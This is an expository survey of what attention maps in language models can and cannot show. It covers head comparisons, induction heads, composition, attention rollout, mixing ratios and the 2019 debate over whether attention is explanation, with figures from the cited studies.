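Recovering the pre-softmax scores would not help much. Elhage and colleagues warn that query-key weights, which determine these scores, are not comparable between different query vectors and have no clearly right way to be normalised. A single score also has no fixed meaning, because adding the same constant to every score in a row leaves the softmax output unchanged.

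### Rows and columns of one map

The length effect also occurs within a single map. Liao and Monz (2024) point out in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* that when each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the first token's row has length one and the last token's row is as long as the text. The first token's weight on itself is therefore always 1, whatever the text or the head.

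Column averages have the same bias. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens in a 10-token text, the first token receives an average weight of 0.29 over the rows that can attend to it, while the last receives 0.10. The map has a dark top-left corner that fades towards the bottom, and a ranking of tokens by average attention received would put the earliest ones at the top. Multiplying each row by the number of tokens available to it before averaging removes the bias for this head, though the earlier limits for strong peaks still apply.

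Comparing weights down a column is safer when the question is how much one token supplied to several positions. Elhage and colleagues note that in a model with one attention layer, an earlier token has the same effect on the prediction at every position that gives it the same weight. In a deeper model, equal weights in a column still mean that the head added the same vector at each position, but later layers may use that vector differently. Models with output gates are an exception because the gate depends on the receiving position.

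### Sentences that differ in one token

The best way to compare a head's behaviour in two sentences is to make them differ in a single token. For example, changing the second "John" to "Tom" in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" leaves no repeated name. If a head at the final "to" had put less weight on the first "John" because the name was repeated, that weight should rise relative to its weight on "Mary" after the change.

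It helps to put the change as late in the sentence as the question allows. In a model where tokens cannot attend to later ones, the vectors for the first "John" and "Mary" do not depend on the tenth token, where the change is, so their keys and values are identical in both runs at every layer. Any change in the ratio of their weights must come from the query at the final "to". Replacing the first "John" instead could change the key of "Mary" as well as the query, and the two maps would not show which of them altered the weights.

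The replacement should also have the same number of tokens as the original. A tokenizer can split one spelling of a word and not another. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Ralph", which may be one token after a space but two ("R" and "alph") at the start of a paragraph. If a replacement name splits in two, the row has one more token to share its attention weight, and every later token shifts by one position. Some heads attend mainly by distance, such as one in Elhage and colleagues' small models that attends to the current or previous token, and a shift can change where such a head attends even if the meaning stays the same.

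The two versions should have the same number of tokens competing for attention and, as far as possible, the same words. The replaced token also competes, so a name should replace another name. Any start-of-text marker should be in both versions or neither, because it often acts as the attention sink.

*Interpretability in the Wild* uses a design of this kind on a larger scale. Its sentences come from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and every name is a single token. The comparison sentences keep the template but contain three unrelated names, so they have no single obvious answer. The researchers averaged a head's output within each template because the tenth token, for example, may be a subject in one template and a preposition in another.

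One pair of sentences is only one observation. Repeating the swap with many names and templates shows how much the result varies. Control swaps that ought to make no difference, such as "park" for "store", are also useful because almost any change moves the weights a little. A shift in the ratio of "Mary" to "John" is only interesting if it is larger than the shifts from these controls.

### Equal weights in different heads

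Two heads can give a token the same weight and have opposite effects on the prediction. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small give the correct name an average weight of 0.59 in the sentences that *Interpretability in the Wild* uses. The negative name movers also attend to names but make the model less likely to predict them, and a reader can't tell the two groups apart from the maps.

The researchers distinguished name movers from negative name movers with a copy score. They took the vector at a name's position after the first layer, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices as if the head had given that position all its weight, and converted the result into a ranking of next tokens. The copy score is the percentage of cases in which the name is among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. For the negative name movers,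 the researchers reversed the sign of the head's output before ranking the tokens. These heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) finds a similar head in the larger GPT-2 Medium. This head also lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to, but it seems to be more selective, lowering the logit of the repeated name without interfering with the heads that copy the other name.

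Within a single name mover head, the attention weight is a good guide to the head's effect. Across 500 samples, *Interpretability in the Wild* reports a correlation above 0.81 between the weight on a name and how far the head's output points towards that name. This supports comparing a head's weights across similar sentences once it is known what its values do. It doesn't give two heads a common scale, because their projected value vectors may differ in length and direction. Comparing heads requires measuring what each one adds, for example with contribution weights calculated against the layer's combined output.

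### What averages hide

People often average the attention maps of all heads in a layer, which hides differences between the heads. In a layer of 12 heads, the average weight on a token is 0.08 if one head puts 0.96 on it and the other eleven put none, but also if every head puts 0.08 on it. If a name mover head and a negative name mover head both put 0.59 on "Mary", their average is 0.59, although much of what they add to the residual stream may cancel.

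Oh and Schuler combined their measures across the heads of GPT-2's last layer, on the stated assumption that every head contributes equally to the prediction. They point out that the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. But these outputs are vectors, and a head with short vectors counts for less in their sum than in an average of attention weights.

The document-retrieval experiment in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* shows how pooling heads can lose a signal. For each head, the researchers ranked the documents by the highest attention score of any token in them. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in layer 19 ranked the relevant document first for 33% of queries. Ranking by the sum of the heads' scores put it first for only 6%. The comparison favours single heads because any of the 16 may succeed. Each query also had only about a dozen close distractors,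 so heads that had only found the right topic would sometimes rank the right document first by chance. A pooled ranking can evidently miss a document that one head ranks first, but the 33% does not mean that anyone could have known which head to trust.

Averaging one head's maps over many sentences can also mislead. In the length example, the weights of 0.451, 0.069 and 0.007 average 0.176, which isn't close to any of them and comes mostly from the shortest text. If a head gives a certain kind of word a weight of 0.9 in one row out of 20 and almost zero in the others, the average is about 0.045, so a specialised head can look like one that barely attends to anything.

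A head may also produce several distinct patterns. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, treated attention maps as images and sorted them automatically by appearance. They ran three sizes of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, on real Java files. Most heads in the smallest model produced only a few groups of similar maps, but some heads in the larger ones produced many. Averaging such a head's maps would mix patterns that never occur at the same time. To keep the maps comparable, Katzy and colleagues cut every input to 256 tokens, so their results do not show how the patterns change with length.

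### From examples to a description of a head

Even when the comparisons are sound, a description of a head can fail on text that wasn't examined in writing it. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool from Anthropic that shows what a head attends to across a large sample of ordinary text, sorted by attention strength. They used it on heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, including some previously studied on a single task.

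One of these was an early-layer head that helps to track line width. At a line break it attends to the previous line break and, together with other heads, computes how many characters the line contains. On ordinary text it also links the parts of long words and years that the tokenizer has split. For example, it attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability" and from "776" to "1" in "1776".

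To check whether these were distinct behaviours, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it added the most. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. Luger and colleagues treat this method as a source of hypotheses, since vectors can separate along directions that do not affect the attention scores. But the three behaviours accounted for most of the examples they browsed, so the name "line-width head" accurately describes only what the head does at line breaks.

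Their description of the year behaviour also needed correcting. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and both the maps and an analysis of individual attention scores suggested that the head handled all of them. But when they tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cutoff. A list of the head's strongest examples is unlikely to reveal such a limit, because years without strong attention never reach the top of the list. The sweep revealed it because it included those years and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

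Another head, in the middle layers, showed a pattern that was hard to recognise in ordinary text but clear in controlled sentences. It attends mostly between names of places, people and teams. In one example it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. This suggested that it might link items that do not belong together. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Picking a city at random would select the foreign one 20% of the time.

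The head's queries and keys help to explain this. After averages were subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero (+0.01) with those of other cities. The head therefore gives the country's own cities low scores rather than giving the foreign city an especially high one. In a list of five cities, softmax then gives the foreign city more weight because it is the only one without a low score. Ordinary text has many other tokens that could receive this weight, which may be one reason the pattern is less clear there.

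When Luger and colleagues returned to ordinary text, they found examples that had nothing to do with places, and others in which all the places were in one region. In one case, the head attended to an apparently unrelated word because of information an earlier head had put there. They conclude that they have isolated part of what the head does with places.

The 98% figure measures how often the head behaves as described in sentences built to fit the description, but not how much of the head's activity on ordinary text the description covers. A claim about a head's role needs both numbers. Getting the second requires sampling rows in which the head is active, without regard to the hypothesis, and counting how many fit the description.

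A description can also be too narrow when the head has only one job. Earlier work had described another head in the same model as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues think the head generally helps the model repeat relevant content from earlier in the text, and that picking an answer is one instance of this. They are not fully convinced, partly because this description is too vague to test on every example.

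Their analysis examines one pair of tokens at a time, so it would miss rules that depend on competition between tokens. For example, a head can attend to token A when it is present and to token B otherwise, by giving A the higher score. The map of a sentence containing both would show almost nothing at B. Replacing only A with a neutral word would reveal the rule.

### Scores and models that cover many texts

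Some general descriptions of heads are reliable, especially when researchers define the behaviour precisely and measure it everywhere it could occur. The standard example is the induction head, which attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. The induction score in *HeadVis* is a head's average weight on all such pairs in a standard collection of text. An older version of the score used strings of random tokens repeated in the same order, which rules out other reasons for attending to the earlier token but gives weaker evidence of how the head behaves on ordinary text.

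The induction score identifies heads of this kind throughout Claude Haiku 3.5. It avoids the selection problem because pairs that receive little attention lower the average. It can miss heads that match something other than identical tokens. Luger and colleagues found such heads mostly in the middle layers. One of them attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", apparently matching the vowel sound. A high score is good evidence that a head attends in the induction pattern, but a low score does not rule out a looser version of it. Because the score averages raw weights, it should fall in longer texts, so heads are best compared on the same collection of texts.

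A learned model can group similar attention maps without anyone defining the patterns in advance. Katzy and colleagues trained one to fill in hidden parts of a map, after taking the logarithm of the weights so that a few large ones would not dominate. They then used the groups to predict whether StarCoder2's next token would be correct. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 70% depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing, so the maps contain some information about whether the token will be correct, but not much for most tasks. The researchers describe the method as a way to find heads worth studying more closely, because it identifies recurring patterns without explaining them.

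Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, produce descriptions that anyone can run. They gave a language model a summary of a head's largest weights on sample texts and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the head's attention map from the text alone. They scored each program on new texts by its overlap with the real map:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

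Here $A$ is the real map and $\hat A$ the predicted one. With the best program for each head, the average score was 0.69 for GPT-2 small, 0.74 for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 0.79 for one with 3 billion. If the rows of both maps add up to one, a score of 0.69 means about 82% of the predicted weight matches the real map.

Attention sinks make such scores easier to reach. If a head puts 80% of its weight on the first token in every row, a program that always picks the first token scores 0.67 without predicting anything about the other 20%. Programs of this type fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads, particularly in the early layers. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with random and uniform attention, but not with a program that always picks the first token, so it is unclear how much of the average comes from sinks.

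The programs were also less specific to their heads than one might expect. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head. Either many heads behave alike, or a summary of a head's largest weights is a poor basis for describing it. Hayes and colleagues favour the first explanation, that some programs are general enough to fit several heads.

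Hayes and colleagues also put the programs into the models, so that a head used the predicted weights with its own value vectors. They replaced the best-fitting heads first. Replacing a quarter of all heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category, such as a first-token program in a head that follows syntax, raised it by more than 1,000% when only 5–10% of heads had been replaced. In GPT-2 and the 3-billion-parameter model, the right programs also did less damage than removing the heads. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, the two did not differ until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. The researchers take this to mean that the best-fitting heads in that model are mostly attention sinks, which it can nearly do without.

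## Why a position in a later layer is not the same as its word

An attention map labels its rows and columns with the words of the input. In the first layer these labels are accurate, because each position's vector contains only information about its own token and, in some models, its place in the text. From the second layer on, each vector also contains information that earlier heads added from other positions. A dark square in a later layer shows that the head gave a high weight to a pair of positions, but the information that produced this weight may have come from other words.

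In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) found that attention weights can stop tracking the importance of words after a single layer. They trained a six-layer transformer to read a sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb is singular or plural. They estimated each word's importance by replacing the word with a placeholder and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. The attention weights at the position from which the model answers had a rank correlation with these changes of 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third. Above the third layer, the weights were almost uniform, perhaps because all the positions carried similar information by then.

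### What goes into a later attention score

Take a model with two attention layers and nothing else. Write $t_i$ for the token vector at position $i$ and $h_i$ for what the first-layer heads have added there. The second layer computes its queries and keys from the sum $t_i + h_i$. If we leave out the rescaling step and the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = t_i M t_j^{\top} + h_i M t_j^{\top} + t_i M h_j^{\top} + h_i M h_j^{\top}, \qquad M = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

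Elhage and colleagues expand second-layer scores in this way. Only the first term depends solely on the two words that label the square. Anyone who explains a later layer's map by its labels assumes that the other three terms are small.

### How an induction head works

In the text "Mary Smith left early, but Mary", an induction head at the second "Mary" attends to "Smith" and makes "Smith" more likely as the next word. Its map has a dark square linking "Mary" to "Smith", which a reader could easily take for a link between first names and surnames. The model actually needs two heads, in different layers:

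1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Smith" attends to "Mary". It adds a vector to the position of "Smith" that marks "Mary" as the preceding token.
2. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the second "Mary" matches the key at "Smith", because that key now contains the mark for "Mary".
3. The induction head's value and output matrices copy the token at the attended position, which raises the probability of "Smith".

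The match comes from the term $t_i M h_j^{\top}$, to which the word "Smith" contributes nothing. If we replaced "Smith" with "Jones", the head would attend to "Jones". The head would lose its match if we instead replaced the first "Mary" with "Anna", even though the two words that label the dark square would stay the same.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current token.

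The map of the previous-token head is misleading too. It shows each token attending to the one before it, which looks too simple to matter, and Elhage and colleagues point out that anyone unaware of the later head would misunderstand the earlier head's role. Gradient methods can also miss that role. When the induction head puts nearly all its weight on "Smith", a tiny change in the key barely moves that weight, so the first "Mary" gets little credit.

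### Composition through queries, keys and values

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an earlier head can affect a later one.

In Q-composition, the earlier head changes the later head's query, so the row label is misleading. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the final "to" is the same word whichever name the sentence repeats. If a head at "to" attends to the unrepeated name, an earlier layer must have added information about the repetition at that position. The map shows a link from "to" to "Mary", but that link depends very little on the word "to".

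K-composition changes the key and makes the column label misleading, as in the induction head.

V-composition changes what the later head moves without changing its attention weights. If the previous-token head has added information about "Mary" at "Smith", a later head that attends to "Smith" may move that information, even if its map shows no weight on "Mary". Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, whose attention map is the matrix product of the two heads' maps. For example, two previous-token heads in successive layers together move information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often see heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, possibly because virtual heads already do this. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and no standard plot shows the maps of these pairs.

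How much composition a model uses is hard to establish. Elhage and colleagues estimated it in a two-layer model from the size of the products of the heads' matrices. Their original diagram showed the induction heads drawing on a single previous-token head. They later found a bug in their software, and the corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. To measure the effect of V-composition, they held all attention weights fixed and removed only the paths through two heads' values. This made little difference in the two-layer model, though they expect these paths, called virtual heads, to matter more in larger models.

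### "Ivory" and an unrelated "a"

Luger and colleagues found a case of K-composition in Claude Haiku 3.5, in the middle-layer head that, in their controlled sentences, attended from a country's name to the one listed city outside that country. In ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

To find out why, they split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal vectors that a separately trained network identifies, and it often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The pair that contributed most was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a".

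The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues ranked all the model's heads by their attention weight from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found an earlier head that attends to "chikumbuso" and adds Zambian features to the position of "a". The later head's keys respond to these same features. The later head had therefore linked a mention of Ivory Coast to information about Zambia that happened to be stored at "a".

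Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia in the passage cut the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with Lusaka, the Zambian capital, cut it to 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. This agrees with the controlled sentences, where the head gave low scores to places that belong together.

The account also seems incomplete. The log-odds of the weight fall by 4.3 when Zambia replaces Ivory Coast, but they fall by a median of 2.9 when another country does. Only about a third of the drop is specific to Zambia, and something else about Ivory Coast must account for the rest. The replacements changed only the query, so the evidence that the earlier head supplied the key comes from splitting up the score and inspecting that head's output. Replacing "chikumbuso" with a name from another country would test this more directly.

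Similarly, the head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" has a key there that contains a feature for a line break following an "ee" sound. A line break has no sound, so the model must have added this information from "dream".

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout is the simplest method for tracing attention back to the input words. It treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes between two positions in one layer. To find how much of an input word reaches a position in a later layer, it multiplies the weights along each path between them and adds up the products.

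Information can also stay where it is, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it. This is the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema represent it by averaging each attention map $A$ (itself usually an average over the layer's heads) with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for every position keeping its own vector. They then multiply the results through the $L$ layers:

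$$\hat A^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}$$

This example uses the three tokens "Mary Smith Mary" in a model with a previous-token head in layer 1 and an induction head in layer 2. The weights are invented, and each triple lists them in token order.

| Layer and row | Attention weights | With the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first "Mary" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
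| Layer 1, "Smith" | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.40, 0.60, 0) |
| Layer 1, second "Mary" | (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | (0.05, 0.35, 0.60) |
| Layer 2, second "Mary" | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.40, 0.55) |

The second "Mary" draws on all three positions in layer 2, and each of those has already drawn on the input in layer 1. Adding up the paths gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{first "Mary"}:&\quad 0.05 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.05 = 0.24\\
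\text{"Smith"}:&\quad 0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.55 \times 0.35 = 0.43\\
\text{second "Mary"}:&\quad 0.55 \times 0.60 = 0.33
\end{aligned}$$

In the layer 2 map alone, "Smith" has a weight of 0.8 and the first "Mary" has 0.1. Rollout narrows this gap, mainly because the position of "Smith" already contains some information from "Mary".

Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest flow that could pass from each input word to the later position. It is much slower than rollout on long texts, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square.

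In the verb experiment, both methods tracked word importance much better than the raw weights did in the last layer, with rank correlations of 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, against 0.29 for the weights. The improvement did not carry over to a small BERT-type model trained to classify film reviews, where the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for the raw weights.

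### How much each layer mixes

Rollout gives equal weight to a layer's attention output and the vector it is added to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the two parts in BERT and found that their contributions are far from equal. They extended their value-weighted attention to include the residual connection and layer normalisation, the rescaling step that follows it in BERT.

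Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $m(y)$ of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $s(y)$ and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. It looks impossible to divide among tokens, but if $y = \sum_j y_j$, then

$$\text{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

This is exact, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means and all the parts share the same $s(y)$. Kobayashi and colleagues could therefore split each output into a part from other positions and a part from the position itself, which includes the residual vector. The mixing ratio is the length of the part from other positions divided by the sum of the two lengths. The table gives the average ratio in BERT-base on Wikipedia text for each choice of what to include in the measure.

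| What the measure includes | Average mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Lengths of weighted vectors | 85.2% |
| Attention weights and an equal residual share, as in rollout | 48.6% |
| Lengths of weighted vectors and of the residual vector | 22.3% |
| The same lengths after layer normalisation | 18.8% |

On average, less than a fifth of what is at a position comes from other positions, although an ordinary attention map makes it look as if almost all of it does. The share is small because the heads add short vectors, and layer normalisation shrinks it further. It was 15% in BERT-large and 37% in a tiny version with few layers.

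This partly justifies the labels. It also fits an earlier finding by Brunner and colleagues that the original token at a position can usually be identified from its vector in BERT, especially in the lower layers. But small changes accumulate across layers, so if each of 12 layers preserves 81.2% of what it receives, only about 8% of the final vector has stayed at its position throughout. With rollout's average of 51.4%, only 0.03% would remain. Both figures are rough because lengths do not combine exactly like proportions.

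In BERT-base, the labels are also less reliable for common words, such as "a" or "to", than for rare ones, such as unusual names, because the positions of common words take in more context. Smaller versions of BERT did not show this pattern.

The residual share can change the result of a trace. If the residual connection in the example counts for 80% and attention for 20%, the totals become 0.06 for the first "Mary", 0.25 for "Smith" and 0.69 for the second "Mary", which now has the largest total instead of "Smith". Ferrando and colleagues avoid choosing a fixed share by multiplying their distance-based contributions, rather than attention weights, through the layers.

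### What tracing leaves out

Rollout multiplies attention maps, as V-composition does, and treats the weights in each map as fixed, so it cannot credit a word for influencing where a later head attends. In the "Mary Smith Mary" example, the first "Mary" has the lowest total under both assumptions about the residual connection, yet the induction head attends to "Smith" only because the first "Mary" came before it. The first "Mary" gets credit only for information moved through the values. Replacing the weights with better measures of contribution, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, does not fix this.

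Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe two versions of a removal test that separate these kinds of influence. After the researchers blank out some input words, the model either recomputes its attention or keeps the attention weights from the original run, in which case the words can affect the output mainly through the values. An induction head's dependence on the first "Mary" would show up fully only when the model recomputes its attention.

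Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic write in *Progress on Attention* that the "core remaining problem" is understanding why models attend where they do. Their preliminary experiments suggest that tracing from one head to another is too simple, because a single attention behaviour may be spread over several heads. They trained a network to imitate an attention layer using separate features. When each feature could use only one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They also found signs that an attention behaviour can extend across layers.

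Rollout and the 2021 decomposition also leave out the feed-forward layers, because the outputs of those layers are not simple sums over the input words. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, but they can transform the information that the heads have brought there. Elhage and colleagues note that these layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Rollout also gives the same result for every possible prediction, because it uses only attention weights. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) proposes a successor that combines gradients with a relevance score for each head and discards negative contributions. The maps from this method can differ depending on which prediction the user wants to explain.

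Rollout is also biased towards the first token in models that predict the next word. Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so any share that reaches the first position stays there. If a text has three tokens and every row divides its attention evenly among the tokens available, rollout assigns the first token 94% of the last position after 12 layers. If the first token is an attention sink with 80% of the weight in every other row, the remaining tokens together get at most 0.2%, even if the sink's value vector is close to zero. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without this restriction and warned that their methods would favour early tokens in models with it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces the same asymmetry to the restriction, which gives early tokens more opportunities to pass on information.

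### Tests on current language models

Recent tests suggest that rollout works poorly on such models. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1-8B 350 questions, each with a text containing the answer. They scored several methods by how highly each ranked the answer's words, with 1 as a perfect score. Rollout scored 0.147, barely above the 0.113 for random rankings. AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards from the output through the model's layers, scored 0.565.

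Lan and colleagues' method, MACS, scored 0.601 without tracing paths between layers. For each input token, it takes the largest weight from any head at the current position in each layer, then multiplies these maxima across the layers. It can do well only if a word's position remains a useful guide to the word in later layers, as Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements suggest for BERT. However, the score is higher when a method highlights the words a person would choose, and it uses each method's best result from any point while the model generates its answer.

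Lan and colleagues also tested faithfulness by preventing the model from attending to high-ranked or low-ranked words and comparing the effects. Rollout scored 0.082, random rankings about zero, MACS 0.315 and AttnLRP 0.323. Rollout contains some information about what the model uses, but much less than the best methods. Its peak memory use averaged 42.6 gigabytes on the texts it could finish, compared with 16.1 for running the model alone.

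A second comparison casts doubt on whether tracing attention weights through the layers, as rollout does, helps. *Noiser* (2025) tested faithfulness on six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. On the first dataset, rollout averaged 0.479 and the last layer's raw weights 0.472, while removing words one at a time scored 3.009. On the second, rollout did worse than the raw weights (0.158 against 0.260). The results for the first dataset list identical scores for two different Gemma models under eight of the ten methods, which looks like a copying error. Without those two models, rollout and the raw weights are still almost equal, at 0.85 and 0.83.

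Raw attention weights are a weak baseline. Huang and Chan tested them on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with every method removing the same expected number of words. When they removed the highest-scoring words, last-layer attention averaged 0.768 in one model and 0.507 in the other, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. When they kept those words instead, attention did better than random (0.493 and 0.461 against 0.427 and 0.365). The methods they tested clearly beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods had ranked the top words badly or the models needed more context.

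Tracing can still help when it starts from better measurements than attention weights. When a model writes out its reasoning, each generated word can carry information from the prompt to the final answer, much as a position carries information between layers. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through these intermediate words instead of measuring only the direct link from the prompt to the answer. On two question-answering datasets with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 8 billion parameters, this improved faithfulness in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average improvement was 16%.

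## Testing whether attention explains a prediction: the dispute since 2019

Much of the evidence on whether attention explains predictions comes from recurrent text classifiers, which are simpler than transformers. A recurrent encoder reads a text one word at a time, often in both directions (the common type is the BiLSTM), and produces a hidden vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden vector a weight, and the model predicts from the weighted average:

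$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Each text has one row of attention weights, and a word can affect the prediction only through this average. That should make attention easier to interpret than in a transformer. But the encoder has already mixed the words, so the vector at "waste" in "what a waste of time" also contains information about its neighbours.

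### Agreement with gradients and word removal

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words mattered, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news articles, tweets, hospital records, question answering and pairs of sentences.

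To test the first expectation, they compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when one word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.34 means that the rankings put 67% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. The table shows the average τ for five of the tasks, with a range where the two classes differ.

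| Task | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | No recurrence, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| Questions that need two facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

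In the model without recurrence, each $h_t$ depends only on its own word, and attention agrees with gradients much better. Part of this improvement follows from the arithmetic. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. If $x_t$ is the input vector of word $t$, the gradient of the score inside $\sigma$ is then

$$\alpha_t\,\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} \ \text{ without recurrence,} \qquad \sum_s \alpha_s\,\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t} \ \text{ with it.}$$

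In an encoder without recurrence, a word's attention weight is a factor in its gradient, so ranking words by gradient is bound to give a similar order to ranking them by attention. In a BiLSTM, each word also influences the hidden vectors at other positions, so its gradient also depends on the attention weights at those positions. The low correlations for the BiLSTM therefore partly measure how much the encoder has mixed information between words.

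### Whether gradients can be the standard

A low correlation between attention weights and gradients is evidence against attention only if gradients explain the prediction correctly. *Order in the Court* (2021), a survey of explanation methods, including attention-based ones, finds that these methods tend to disagree with one another. If so, low correlation is not specific to attention, and it cannot show which of two methods is wrong.

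Two methods can also disagree while both describe the model correctly, because they measure different things. Suppose a model's output equals the strength of a word's evidence, capped at 1, and the strength is 2. The gradient is zero because a tiny change in the strength doesn't change the output, but deleting the word lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth. A better argument for their view is that these two measures agreed with each other more than either did with BiLSTM attention. On average, the τ between gradients and leave-one-out was about 0.25 higher than the τ between attention and gradients, and about 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and leave-one-out. But gradients and leave-one-out both measure the effect of a word at the input, while an attention weight applies to a hidden vector later in the model,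 so we should expect some gap even if attention described its own step perfectly.

In the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but criticised the experiments with alternative weights.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden vectors fixed and changed the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and took the median change in the prediction, which was often small even when one word had a very large weight. One film review contained the words "what a waste of time". The attention map highlighted "waste", and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of 0.006.

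"Attention is not Explanation" then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while moving the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). It measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical rows and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, when two rows put their weight on entirely different words. For many texts, the search came close to this maximum. In the paper's example, the adversarial map highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and the probability stayed at 0.01.

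Similar hidden vectors would produce both results, because an average of nearly identical vectors is nearly the same whatever the weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020), a review of the dispute, cites later work by Mohankumar and colleagues, who found that the hidden vectors of recurrent models were very similar. Training the models to keep these vectors distinct made their decisions more sensitive to the removal of highly weighted items.

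The hospital records were an exception. When a model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search for adversarial weights mostly failed. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records indicate diabetes so strongly that the model must attend to them.

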